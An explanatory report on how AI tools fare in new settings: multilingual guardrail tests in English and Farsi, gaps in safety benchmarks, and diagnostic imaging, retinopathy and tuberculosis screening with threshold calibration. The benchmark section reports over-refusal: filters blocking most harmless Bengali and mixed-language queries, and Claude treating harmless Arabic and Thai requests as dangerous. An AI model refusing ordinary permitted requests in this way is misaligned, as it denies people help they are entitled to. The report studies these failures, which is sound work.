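*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test by the software company Mozilla.ai, isolates the effect of the language in which a filter's policy is written. The team wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three LLMs answered all 60, and three filters scored each of the 180 answers twice, once against an English policy and once against a Farsi policy with the same meaning, so the two scores should have matched. One filter, Glider, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 43% of the answers. Another, GPT-5-nano, switched between pass and fail for about 15%.

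The third filter, FlowJudge, changed its scores by two points for only 2% of the answers, but it was consistent partly because it was lenient. A Farsi-speaking member of the team rated Mistral Small's answers at 3.55 out of 5 in Farsi and 4.10 in English. With the English policy, FlowJudge gave the Farsi answers 4.65 and the English answers 4.20, so a charity relying on it would have concluded that Farsi speakers got the better advice. Only one person rated the answers. Glider and FlowJudge ran once each, so some of Glider's changes may be random.

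The test also shows why general safety policies are not enough. Seemingly harmless advice, such as telling a political refugee to contact their embassy, could expose them to arrest. People who know the users' situation need to write such cases into the policy.

### What public safety tests leave out

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Translation from English was the main source of test items, though most benchmarks mixed it with local or machine-written text, and eight used only local text. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks concentrated on low-resource languages, and 18 did not account for dialects or mixed languages. That omission matters because one benchmark found that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in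 colloquial Indonesian and Javanese.

Only five of the safety benchmarks systematically measured false alarms or false refusals. On one of these, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous. On another, filters that block unusual-looking text stopped 87% of harmless Bengali queries and 98% of harmless mixed-language queries. Mustafa and Wu's counts are approximate because their ratings matched only 51% of the time when they scored a sample separately.

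A health programme can fill part of this gap itself. Local staff could write harmless questions that sound alarming, in the mixture of languages that patients speak, and native speakers could label each reply as a useful answer, a refusal or a failure to understand. Fifty questions would reveal a common problem but could miss a rare one. If the model refused none of them, its true rate of false refusals could still be as high as 6%.

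## What happens when diagnostic AI moves to a new population

Software that analyses eye photographs or blood slides can work well in one hospital and badly in another, even though it processes no language. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use. Testers check for this shift through external validation, which tests the finished system on people, places or equipment that were not involved in its development.

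*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) names five kinds of shift. The examples here apply them to photographs of the eye.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example in eye screening |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The people, such as their ages, diets or ethnicities | Older patients have more cataracts, which blur the photograph |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | A tool moves from a diabetes clinic to general outpatients |
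| Manifestation | How the disease looks in the body | Patients arrive after years of untreated diabetes, with more advanced damage |
| Acquisition | The equipment and how people use it | A health centre has a cheaper camera and no eye drops |
| Annotation | What counts as the disease, and who decides | One programme counts mild damage and another does not |

Several things usually change at once when diagnostic AI moves to a new population. A programme that moves from a city hospital to a village health centre gets different patients, a different camera and often a different person deciding who is ill. If the system then scores lower, it is impossible to tell from that score alone which change caused the drop.

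### When a disease is rarer

A change in prevalence can make a tool's results much less useful even if the tool works exactly as well as before. The share of positive results that are right (PPV) depends on the share of people who have the disease, p:

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. In a hospital where 20% of patients are ill, a positive result is right 69% of the time, as in district A in the earlier example. In a village of 1,000 people where 2% are ill, the tool flags 18 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so a positive result is right only 16% of the time. If everyone flagged travels to the district hospital, about five people make the trip unnecessarily for each person who needs it.

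At low prevalence, PPV depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the tool caught every case in the village, PPV would rise only from 16% to 17%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would increase PPV to 65%.

Moving the tool the other way, from the village to the hospital, makes a negative result less reassuring. In the village, one in 442 people who test negative is ill, compared with one in 37 at the hospital.

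Clinics can easily mistake one kind of shift for another. The tool flags 26% of patients at the hospital and 12% in the village. The rate could be lower because people in the village are healthier, but a poor camera that cut the tool's sensitivity to 18% among the hospital's patients would produce the same drop. To tell which explanation is right, clinics would need true diagnoses for some of the people the tool cleared.

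The remedy depends on what has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a technique that corrects for a change of scanner will fail if the change is actually in prevalence. It proposes software that identifies whether a detected shift is in prevalence, the images, or both. If prevalence has changed, a clinic may need a second test for people with positive results or, as with tuberculosis software, a different decision threshold.

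### When the camera or the definition changes

The clearest evidence on equipment comes from cervical screening. In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) tested a program that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. They trained it on pictures from specialised and professional cameras, then ran it on pictures taken with one model of Samsung phone in six low- and middle-income countries.

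The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen picture of precancer higher than a randomly chosen picture without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The program's AUC was 0.82 on the familiar cameras and 0.60 on the phone, where it labelled no pictures normal.

To separate the effect of the phone from that of the country, Ahmed and colleagues trained a version that included phone pictures from five of the countries and tested it on the sixth, Bolivia. The AUC for precancer recovered to 0.79. They conclude that a new device reduces the program's performance more than a new country does, and that the program can be used in a new country without retraining if it has already been trained on pictures from the same type of camera.

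The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The AUC for identifying normal pictures fell from 0.88 to 0.65 on the phone and recovered only to 0.70 in Bolivia, which contributed just 88 women. The mix of cases also differed greatly between countries. Every Brazilian picture showed precancer and no Kenyan picture was normal, so the program may partly have learned to recognise where a picture was taken instead of the disease.

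Retraining improved the program's results on phone pictures. It still misclassified 66% of the test cases after retraining with pictures from 65 women, but only 28% with pictures from 350 women. A screening programme that changes its camera may therefore need pictures from a few hundred local women with confirmed diagnoses before it can rely on the tool again.

An AI tool's accuracy score can change when a study defines the disease differently, even if the tool stays the same. Laboratories can diagnose malaria by looking for parasites under a microscope or by testing for their DNA with PCR, which is more sensitive. Faratisha, Yunita and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic*, cite studies in which microscopists found only 73% to 88% of the infections that PCR did. If an AI tool detects an infection that the microscopist missed,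 the result counts as a false positive in a study that checks it against microscopy, but as a true positive in one that checks it against PCR.

Across the ten studies pooled in the review, the AI tools had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 91.4% against microscopy, and 90.7% and 88.3% against PCR. The differences between the two comparisons are well within the margins of error. The review also found that badly stained slides caused false alarms and that the tools missed more infections when the blood contained few parasites.

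### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. Treatment greatly reduces the risk of blindness, so health services photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to find the damage early.

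Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google tried its system there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses sent photographs to a specialist and could wait ten weeks for a result. Google's system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle return one within ten minutes.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe observing and interviewing nurses who used Google's diagnostic system in 11 Thai clinics. Google had designed the system to reject poor photographs rather than give an unreliable result. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on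 another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease in the photograph. The system also needed an internet connection, and one nurse said slow uploads had limited a clinic to ten patients in its first two hours.

Testing accuracy on good photographs would not have revealed any of these problems, though some were easy to fix once somebody had noticed them. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed its rules so that an eye specialist reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

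In a later, larger study at nine Thai clinics, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed 7,651 patients. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked the same images, and specificity was about 95% for both. The system therefore performed well in a new country when it had a readable photograph, but the study left out people whose eyes could not be photographed. In a commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the hoped-for benefits, such as more patients following up a referral, "implied but unproven", and added that patients might have no specialist to go to.

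### Two Indian studies that seem to disagree

In 2025, two studies from India gave very different impressions of the same kind of software.

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs. For severe or proliferative disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded the four cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral.

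In the north, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues invited five companies to test their tools on photographs from public clinics (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025). One company declined, and a tool with US approval was withdrawn after early results showed low specificity. According to the study's summary, the remaining three tools had a sensitivity of 60% to 80% and a specificity of 14% to 96%.

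The studies differ in almost everything that could affect a score, so their results are not enough to conclude that Google's software is good and the others are bad, or that such tools fail in public clinics.

| | Google's system | The three other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Disease to find | Severe or proliferative | Any, including mild |
| How common it was | 3.7% of readable photographs | 27.5% of readable eyes |
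| Sites | 45 hospitals, diabetes clinics and vision centres | One hospital department and one primary health centre |
| Sample | 4,537 people | 250 people, 500 eyes |
| Camera | Three models, including one by the Indian maker Forus | One Forus model |
| Eye drops to widen the pupil | If all the first photographs were unreadable | None |
| Who set the right answer | Three US ophthalmologists, who had to agree | One ophthalmologist |

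The definition of disease probably matters most. Mild retinopathy may be a few tiny red dots, which are much harder to see than severe damage. In the Tamil Nadu sample, the ophthalmologists found 126 mild cases, 411 moderate ones and 146 that were severe or proliferative. A tool that flagged 40% of the mild cases, 80% of the moderate ones and 97% of the severe or proliferative ones would have a sensitivity of 97% if only that last group counted as disease, and 76% if all three did.

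Keeping only photographs on which three experts agreed also helps a tool's score, because it removes some of the hardest ones.

The cheap camera is a weaker explanation than it seems. One of the cameras used in Tamil Nadu came from the same maker, Forus, and Google's system had caught 89% to 93% of moderate or worse cases with a Forus camera in earlier tests at two Indian eye hospitals. Those were specialist hospitals, however, while the north Indian study included a primary health centre. The developers had also used images from Indian hospitals to build Google's system, so Tamil Nadu was not an entirely new setting for it.

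The 14% specificity also needs care, because it belongs to a tool that flagged 446 of the 500 eyes. The study's other figures imply that it caught about 98% of the diseased ones. The summary's sensitivity range of 60% to 80% leaves that result out, although the discussion section gives 59.7% to 97.7%. The tool with the lowest sensitivity flagged only 122 eyes, so its specificity must have been far higher than 14%.

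Mirugwe's account is therefore misleading when it treats these ranges as a drop in one algorithm's sensitivity from 87%. Mirugwe also cites the Indian study for the 87%, but the figure is not in it. It probably comes from the US trial of a different program, whose sensitivity was 87.2% according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. The Indian study does not show how far any tool's score had fallen.

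It does show that approved or commercially available tools can perform very differently on the same patients, so a health service that bought the first one it was offered could have referred nearly everyone. The best of the three still missed almost a third of the diseased eyes, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%.

Duggal and colleagues then asked the company behind the best tool to improve it, and tested the new version on 343 patients at a community health centre in Punjab. They report that sensitivity for any retinopathy rose to 99.6% while specificity fell to 64.7%. But by their own counts, the tool flagged 124 eyes and the experts found disease in 189, so sensitivity cannot have been above 66%. The counts fit almost exactly if the two figures were swapped, with sensitivity at 64.7% and specificity at 99.6%. In that case, the changes barely affected how much disease the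 tool found.

The published figures are consistent for moderate or worse disease, where sensitivity was 78.9% and specificity was 98.1%. The tool detected only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can also destroy sight.

### Unreadable photographs

The two Indian studies also handled bad photographs in opposite ways. Google's system classified 20.9% of the sampled images as unreadable, while the ophthalmologists classified 13.1% that way. Patients with unreadable images are referred, which is safe but expensive. Based on the published counts, at least 36% of the sampled images met one of the conditions for referral, which helps explain why no severe case was missed.

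The north Indian tool accepted photographs of 99.5% of eyes at the health centre. The experts could not read the photographs of 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts, and the tool accepted all 21. A clinic using the tool would have made fewer pointless referrals, but some patients would have gone home with a result based on a photograph that the experts could not read.

Google's system could not read 32.5% of images from people over 60, compared with 14.9% of images from younger people. Sensitivity and specificity don't reflect this gap because they cover only the readable images. Testers should therefore also report the share of people in each group who get no result.

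Better conditions can make many such photographs readable. In the north Indian project, poor lighting and power problems at first left 26% of images unreadable. The team blacked out the windows, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes to widen their pupils, and reinforced the equipment. The share of readable images then rose to 95.6%.

*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested a phone-based camera with offline AI software on patients in the general outpatient department of a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. The software found 10 of the 11 people with moderate or worse retinopathy, a sensitivity of 90.9%, and wrongly flagged only 4 of the 1,187 others.

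With 11 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to almost 100%. The team had planned for 139 cases, assuming that 10% of participants would have the disease. But most outpatients did not have diabetes, and only 0.9% of those in the analysis had retinopathy serious enough to refer. The team estimated that it would have needed about 15,140 people to reach the planned precision.

The specificity estimate of 99.7% is more precise, and it explains why 10 of the 14 positive results were correct despite the low prevalence. However, it comes mainly from people without diabetes, whose eyes are probably easier to classify correctly as negative. The software might produce more false positives in a diabetes clinic.

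A quarter of the adults got no result. The team could not get usable photographs from 232 people, most of whom had dense cataracts, and another 159 had no readable eye. Among people who knew they had diabetes and stayed in the study, 35% had no readable eye, compared with 10% of everyone else, so the software was least likely to produce a result for the people with most reason to be screened. A later examination found serious retinopathy in one person whose photograph had been unreadable. Counting that case as missed would lower the sensitivity to 10 in 12, or 83%.

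Evidence from other countries also cannot replace testing in Liberia. Sam and colleagues cite a community programme on the Caribbean island of Dominica that used the same software and camera platform and found a sensitivity of 77.5% to 80.4%, while Indian studies had reported 93% to 100%.

Finding disease also helps little if patients cannot reach treatment. In Monrovia, 218 of the 739 people referred for any eye problem attended the eye clinic. In Punjab, nine of 64 followed up on their referral, and five of those went to a facility that had no eye care. Patients who stayed away most often gave the harvest as their reason.

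### When only the patients differ

When diagnostic AI moves to a poorer setting, the patients and the equipment usually change together. One large English study comes closer to isolating the effect of a change in patients. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Owen (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from a single, ethnically diverse screening programme in north-east London. The systems had high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease and performed equitably across population subgroups. Chaudhry, Chandrasekaran and Rudnicka (2026), in *Response to letter*, say that these subgroups included ethnic groups.

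This is good evidence that a patient's ethnicity does not necessarily make such software fail. But a Bangladeshi patient in London goes through the same programme as everyone else there, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform for a patient in rural Bangladesh whose clinic has a different camera and an unreliable power supply.

The eight systems may also be better than average. AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025) reports that researchers invited 25 companies, so 17 did not take part. Companies that expect a poor result have a reason to stay away, and in India one withdrew after getting a poor result. Health services could avoid this problem by requiring an independent local test before they buy a system.

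### Does AI still beat clinicians elsewhere?

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) reviewed studies of medical AI tools that had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use. They found 510 studies published by January 2024, but 339 lacked the necessary details about patients or performance. The remaining 171 covered 209,772 patients. None of the studies came from a low-income country, and only 4.9% of those that gave a location, about eight studies, came from lower-middle-income countries.

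| Patients | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as the tool's development | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| A different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |
| Black and multiracial patients | 79.7% | 79.2% | 0.93 |

The tools were more accurate than clinicians in the settings where they were developed, but not elsewhere. The two rows come from different studies, often of different diseases, so the same tools did not necessarily become 8.8 points less accurate when they moved. But clinicians scored about the same in both, which suggests that the cases elsewhere were not much harder.

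Chen, Li and Lin interpret the results for under-represented patients optimistically. They describe a "performance parity paradox", in which AI stops outperforming clinicians but remains about as good as they are. A tool that good would be valuable where there are few specialists.

The figures do not show that AI performs as well as clinicians, because a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance. In lower-middle-income countries, AI scored 5.5 points below clinicians, a gap almost as large as the 5.6-point lead that counts as a clear advantage for AI in its home setting. The gap failed to reach statistical significance only because there were so few studies. Its p-value implies that the true difference could be from about 21 points in the clinicians' favour to 10 points in the AI's. For tools that moved to any new country or city, the range is narrower, from about 8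 points worse than clinicians to 4 points better.

The racial comparison is even weaker. When a study did not report patients' race, the reviewers inferred it from the country by matching the World Health Organization's regions to US census categories. Every patient in such a British study could count as White, including those of Nigerian or Bangladeshi descent. The comparison by race therefore partly repeats the comparison by country, and it cannot show whether a tool works equally well for Black and White patients in the same hospital.

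Overall accuracy also depends on prevalence, which makes it a poor measure for comparing a tool's performance between places. Where 2% of people are ill, a tool that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate.

The reviewers warn that comparing AI with local clinicians can set too low a standard where care is weak, though their data do not show this. Clinicians in the studies from lower-middle-income countries scored higher than those in richer countries, perhaps because the studies took place in leading hospitals. If so, the review provides even less evidence about the rural clinics where a tool as good as a doctor would help most.

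## Setting decision thresholds for each population

A health programme that cannot retrain an imported tool can usually change its decision threshold, or cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more ill people but sends more healthy people for tests. This balance differs between groups, so the same model can be fair at one cut-off and unfair at another. Some of the best evidence for this comes from software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

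### From a score to a sputum test

The software gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. The programme asks people who score above the cut-off to cough up sputum, which a laboratory checks for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium, often with a test called Xpert. A high score alone should not lead to treatment.

A computer-aided detection score is not the probability that someone has tuberculosis. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among people tested in Uganda, 24% of those who scored 0.9 or more had tuberculosis, as did 0.8% of those who scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

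The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021 for people aged 15 and over and approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Younger children have no recommended cut-off. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, explain that children often have swollen lymph nodes or faint changes instead of the cavities common in adults, so software trained on adults may miss their disease.

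### Scars and hidden disease

People who have had tuberculosis tend to get more false alarms because of their lung scars. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) reports that in South Africa, with the same cut-off of 0.5 for both groups, one product, qXR, correctly cleared 87% of healthy people who had never had tuberculosis but only 37% of those who had.

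As a less extreme example, suppose a programme screens 1,000 people who have had tuberculosis before and 1,000 who have not. In each group, 2% are ill now and the software catches 90% of them. At the shared cut-off, its specificity is 60% in the first group and 90% in the second.

| | Ill people found (of 20) | Healthy people sent for a test (of 980) | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tuberculosis | 18 | 392 | 23 |
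| No earlier tuberculosis | 18 | 98 | 6 |

An unneeded sputum test harms a person much less than a missed case of tuberculosis, but in a busy laboratory it can delay someone else's result. The example probably overstates how many tests are unneeded, because people who have had tuberculosis before are more likely than others to have it now.

HIV can have the opposite effect, because tuberculosis tends to cause fewer cavities in people with HIV, which makes it harder to see. Chen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which two products were about 13 points less sensitive in people with HIV, while a third showed no clear difference. Qin and colleagues found no significant difference either, but only 65 people in their study had both HIV and tuberculosis, so the study would more likely than not have missed a ten-point gap.

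Older people can have both more false positives and more missed cases. In Uganda, tuberculosis was about equally common in people above and below the age of 40, but 26% of the older group scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of the younger group. Other lung conditions probably explain most of the difference. In South Africa, sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5 was lower in people over 55 than in younger adults.

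### Why published cut-offs do not transfer

Qin and colleagues compared 12 commercial products on X-rays from 774 people in South Africa's national tuberculosis survey, 258 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The table shows five of the products.

| Product | AUC | Cut-off that catches about 90% of cases | Specificity at that cut-off | Sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.90 | 0.07 | 68% | 80% |
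| Nexus | 0.90 | 0.48 | 67% | 89% |
| qXR | 0.88 | 0.18 | 62% | 81% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 63% | 86% |
| XrayAME | below 0.80 | 0.02 | 37% | below 50% |

Lunit and Nexus were almost equally good at telling ill people from healthy ones, but they needed very different cut-offs. A programme that switched from Nexus to Lunit and kept a cut-off of 0.5 would miss 20 in 100 cases instead of 11.

The same version of a product can also need different cut-offs in different places. An earlier study reported that CAD4TB, which scores from 0 to 100, caught 90% of cases at a cut-off of 50. In the South African sample, that cut-off caught only 64%, and catching 90% required a cut-off of 3.

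Software updates cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues describe a new version of Lunit that gave higher scores than the old one. Keeping the old cut-off would have reduced specificity from 46% to 23%, raising false alarms from 54 to 77 per 100 healthy people.

The table probably underestimates specificity for screening whole communities. The survey tested only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, and Sung and colleagues point out that leaving out everyone else removes many of the easiest cases to clear.

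### Local calibration, step by step

WHO calls it essential to calibrate the cut-off for each product, setting and population. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, published in 2021, sets out how to do it:

1. Define where the programme will use the software and for whom. Fewer than 5% of people in community screening typically have tuberculosis, compared with 10% to 20% of people referred for testing at a clinic, whose disease also tends to be more advanced. Each setting needs its own study.
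2. Invite everyone who would be eligible for screening, except pregnant women and people under 15.
3. X-ray all of them and test everyone's sputum, whatever their score, so that the study also counts the cases a cut-off would miss.
4. Enter the scores and test results into WHO's online calculator, which estimates the missed cases, unneeded tests and costs at every possible cut-off.
5. Choose the cut-off that best fits the programme's aims, budget and laboratory capacity.

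To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five points, the study needs this many people with tuberculosis:

1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138

If 2% of people are ill, the programme must test 6,900 to find 138 who are. At WHO's assumed price of $13 per Xpert test, that costs about $90,000, plus about $1,000 for ethical approval and a study manager's salary. One site running ten tests a day, 20 days a month, would need almost three years. Five sites would need about seven months.

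WHO also allows a cheaper design that uses 138 people already known to have tuberculosis and 138 known not to, but warns that these participants may not represent the people the programme will screen.

Setting a separate cut-off for a group requires a full-sized sample from that group. In Uganda, only 1.4% of the people screened said they had been treated for tuberculosis before. If 2% of these previously treated people currently had the disease, ordinary screening would have to reach about half a million people to find 138 cases among them. A programme would need to seek such people out, for example through clinics' treatment registers.

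Choosing a cut-off only to minimise the cost per case found can leave most ill people undiagnosed, as WHO's fictional prison example shows. Its figures imply a population of 100,000, of whom 3,000 are ill. A cut-off of 10 out of 100 misses only 14 cases but sends almost 92,000 people for a test, at $614 per case found. A cut-off of 99 reduces the cost to $327 per case found but misses 93% of the cases.

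### What a project in Manila did instead

Many programmes cannot afford the full study. The Stop TB Partnership, an international tuberculosis alliance, lists simpler options that range from setting the cut-off once ("set and forget") to adjusting it repeatedly. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières project adjusted its cut-off in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila.

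Before using CAD4TB, the project's radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through the software and found that the 224th-highest score was 27. It set the starting threshold slightly lower, at 25, to avoid missing cases.

The laboratory could take 30 referrals a day, and the team screened up to 87 people a day, so the team could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks the software referred 37.5%, so the team raised the cut-off score to 28. Eight months later, only 1.5% of tests on people scoring 28 to 31 had been positive, compared with 3.5% for scores of 32 to 35, so the team raised the cut-off again, to 32.

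The team estimated that raising the cut-off from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases, or one missed case for every 57 tests saved. The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, or one for every 18 tests saved. The project screened 14,739 people in a year and found 633 cases.

This method is cheap, and health workers told interviewers that seeing the project's own data made them trust the software more. Its main weakness is that the team tested people who scored below 28 only if they had symptoms or a radiologist overrode the software. The other ill people in this group were not counted, so the true share of missed cases is unknown. Matching the radiologists' referral rate also doesn't guarantee that the software refers the same people as the radiologists, or the people who are ill.

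The team had no reliable data on HIV either, so it could not check whether the cut-off missed tuberculosis more often in people with HIV than in people without it. Asking people about HIV and earlier tuberculosis, and testing a random sample of low scorers, would give much better evidence of whether the cut-off is fair. A programme can also expand its laboratory instead of raising the cut-off, as the Manila project did when it bought two more Xpert machines and hired two technicians.

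### Should each group have its own cut-off?

Sung and colleagues tested this idea with data from 45,758 people in Uganda. For each of four age and sex groups, they found the qXR score at which about 1 in 50 people would have a positive sputum test. They compared these four cut-offs with a single cut-off that had the same overall specificity, then repeated the analysis using 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 50.

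| | Cut-off at a 1 in 50 chance | Cut-off at a 1 in 100 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15 to 39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Women aged 15 to 39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Single cut-off for everyone | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Sensitivity with four cut-offs | 76.9% | 85.1% |
| Sensitivity with one cut-off | 75.0% | 83.5% |

At the 1 in 50 level, using four cut-offs identified about two more of every 100 ill people for the same number of unneeded tests. The evidence for this gain is weak. It was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the similar gain at the 1 in 100 level was not significant. The team also chose and tested the cut-offs on the same people, which tends to overstate how well they work.

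The sensitivities are uncertain because the team did not test the 83% of people who scored below 0.1 and instead assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity with four cut-offs would be 64% instead of 77%.

The best argument for separate cut-offs is that the same score can indicate a different chance of illness in different groups. When tests are scarce, giving them to the people most likely to be ill finds more cases. In the earlier example, suppose a higher cut-off for people with previous tuberculosis raised specificity in that group from 60% to 75% and lowered sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The programme would miss two more cases in the group but save 149 tests. If it used those tests elsewhere and one in 50 found a case, it would find about three more cases, a net gain of one.

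But the Ugandan cut-offs help some people at the expense of others. At the 1 in 50 level, a man of 30 who scores 0.50 gets a test and a woman of 45 who scores 0.80 does not. With the single cut-off, the reverse happens. The higher cut-off for older women cannot find any more of those who are ill and will probably miss some, even as overall sensitivity improves. At the 1 in 100 level both the man and the woman get a test, so paying for more tests would ease the conflict.

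The choice of cut-offs depends on what they are supposed to equalise. With the Ugandan cut-offs, the chance of disease at which a person gets a test is the same for everyone, which is closer to equal calibration than to equal error rates. Qin and colleagues instead looked for the cut-offs at which qXR would detect 90% of cases in each group. These were 0.34 for people with earlier tuberculosis and 0.14 for everyone else, but specificity was still only 33% and 66% respectively. Changing the cut-offs cannot make the software better at telling scars from active disease.

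Separate cut-offs also require information that programmes often lack. HIV status was unknown for 45% of the people in the Ugandan study, and some people may not want to disclose it at a screening tent in a market. Splitting by age, sex and earlier tuberculosis would require eight cut-offs, and the programme would have to recheck them all after each software update.

Doctors already consider age, sex and medical history when they decide whom to test, and a single cut-off also affects groups unequally. Some people will still object on principle to a rule that tests men at a lower score than women. Their objection is stronger when a programme hides the rule or cannot show that it finds more cases.

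A model can also combine the X-ray score with age, sex, HIV status and earlier tuberculosis. One such model, cited by Chen and colleagues, raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity, but only in past data. For people with earlier tuberculosis, they suggest a separate follow-up that compares the new X-ray with old ones, since an unchanged scar is less worrying than a new shadow.

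For people with HIV who have symptoms or are seriously ill, a low score should never prevent a test. Chen and colleagues note that WHO recommends giving them rapid sputum and urine tests at the same time. They also report that at a clinic for people with advanced HIV in Mozambique, qXR at a cut-off of 0.5 flagged only 58 of 116 patients whom doctors diagnosed with tuberculosis. Laboratory tests confirmed only 24 of those diagnoses, so the software's true sensitivity is uncertain, but the result is worrying enough that clinicians should not rely on the score.

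Most programmes should probably start by setting one locally calibrated cut-off that meets a minimum sensitivity in every group, testing people with HIV directly, and arranging separate follow-up for people who have had tuberculosis before. Cut-offs by age and sex are worth adding if tests are scarce, a local trial shows that these cut-offs find more cases, and the programme publishes how many cases it misses in each group.

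## Errors of exclusion in aid, welfare and identity systems

A cash-aid programme also needs a cut-off, but its budget usually determines where the cut-off falls. If there is money for 60,000 people, software ranks everyone by estimated poverty and the programme pays the 60,000 who look poorest. The worst error is leaving out someone entitled to help, because that person may go hungry and the programme may never find out.

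### Two errors in one village

Suppose a village has eight households and a programme has money for the poorest four, A to D. The programme uses phone records to predict how much each household spends per person per day.

| Household | True spending | Predicted spending | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.90 | None (no phone) | No |
| B | $1.00 | $1.10 | Yes |
| C | $1.20 | $1.90 | No |
| D | $1.30 | $1.20 | Yes |
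| E | $1.60 | $1.30 | Yes |
| F | $1.80 | $1.40 | Yes |
| G | $2.20 | $2.00 | No |
| H | $3.00 | $2.60 | No |

exclusion error = entitled households left unpaid / all entitled households = 2 / 4 = 50%

inclusion error = paid households that are not entitled / all paid households = 2 / 4 = 50%

Exclusion error is 1 − sensitivity, and inclusion error is 1 − PPV. They are equal here because the programme pays as many households as are entitled. With money for a fifth household, it would also pay C, which would cut exclusion error to 25% and inclusion error to 40%. Household A would still get nothing, because it has no score. A test that covered only phone owners would omit A and give an exclusion error of 33% (one household in three) instead of 50%.

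### Predicting poverty from phones and satellites

Governments of poor countries seldom know what people earn. Many use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's spending from things an interviewer can check, such as the roof, the number of rooms and the number of children. Visiting every household is expensive. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) puts the cost of a short survey in Ethiopia at $13 per household and considers a hypothetical programme that makes payments of $100. Surveying 1,000 households would therefore cost as much as 130 payments.

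Phone records are a cheaper substitute:

1. Researchers interview a sample of phone users and measure their spending or possessions.
2. With the users' consent, they match the answers to the phone company's records, which show when, where and with whom each person communicated, but not what they said.
3. Software turns the records into hundreds of measures, such as how many people someone calls and how far they travel.
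4. A model learns which patterns go with low spending.
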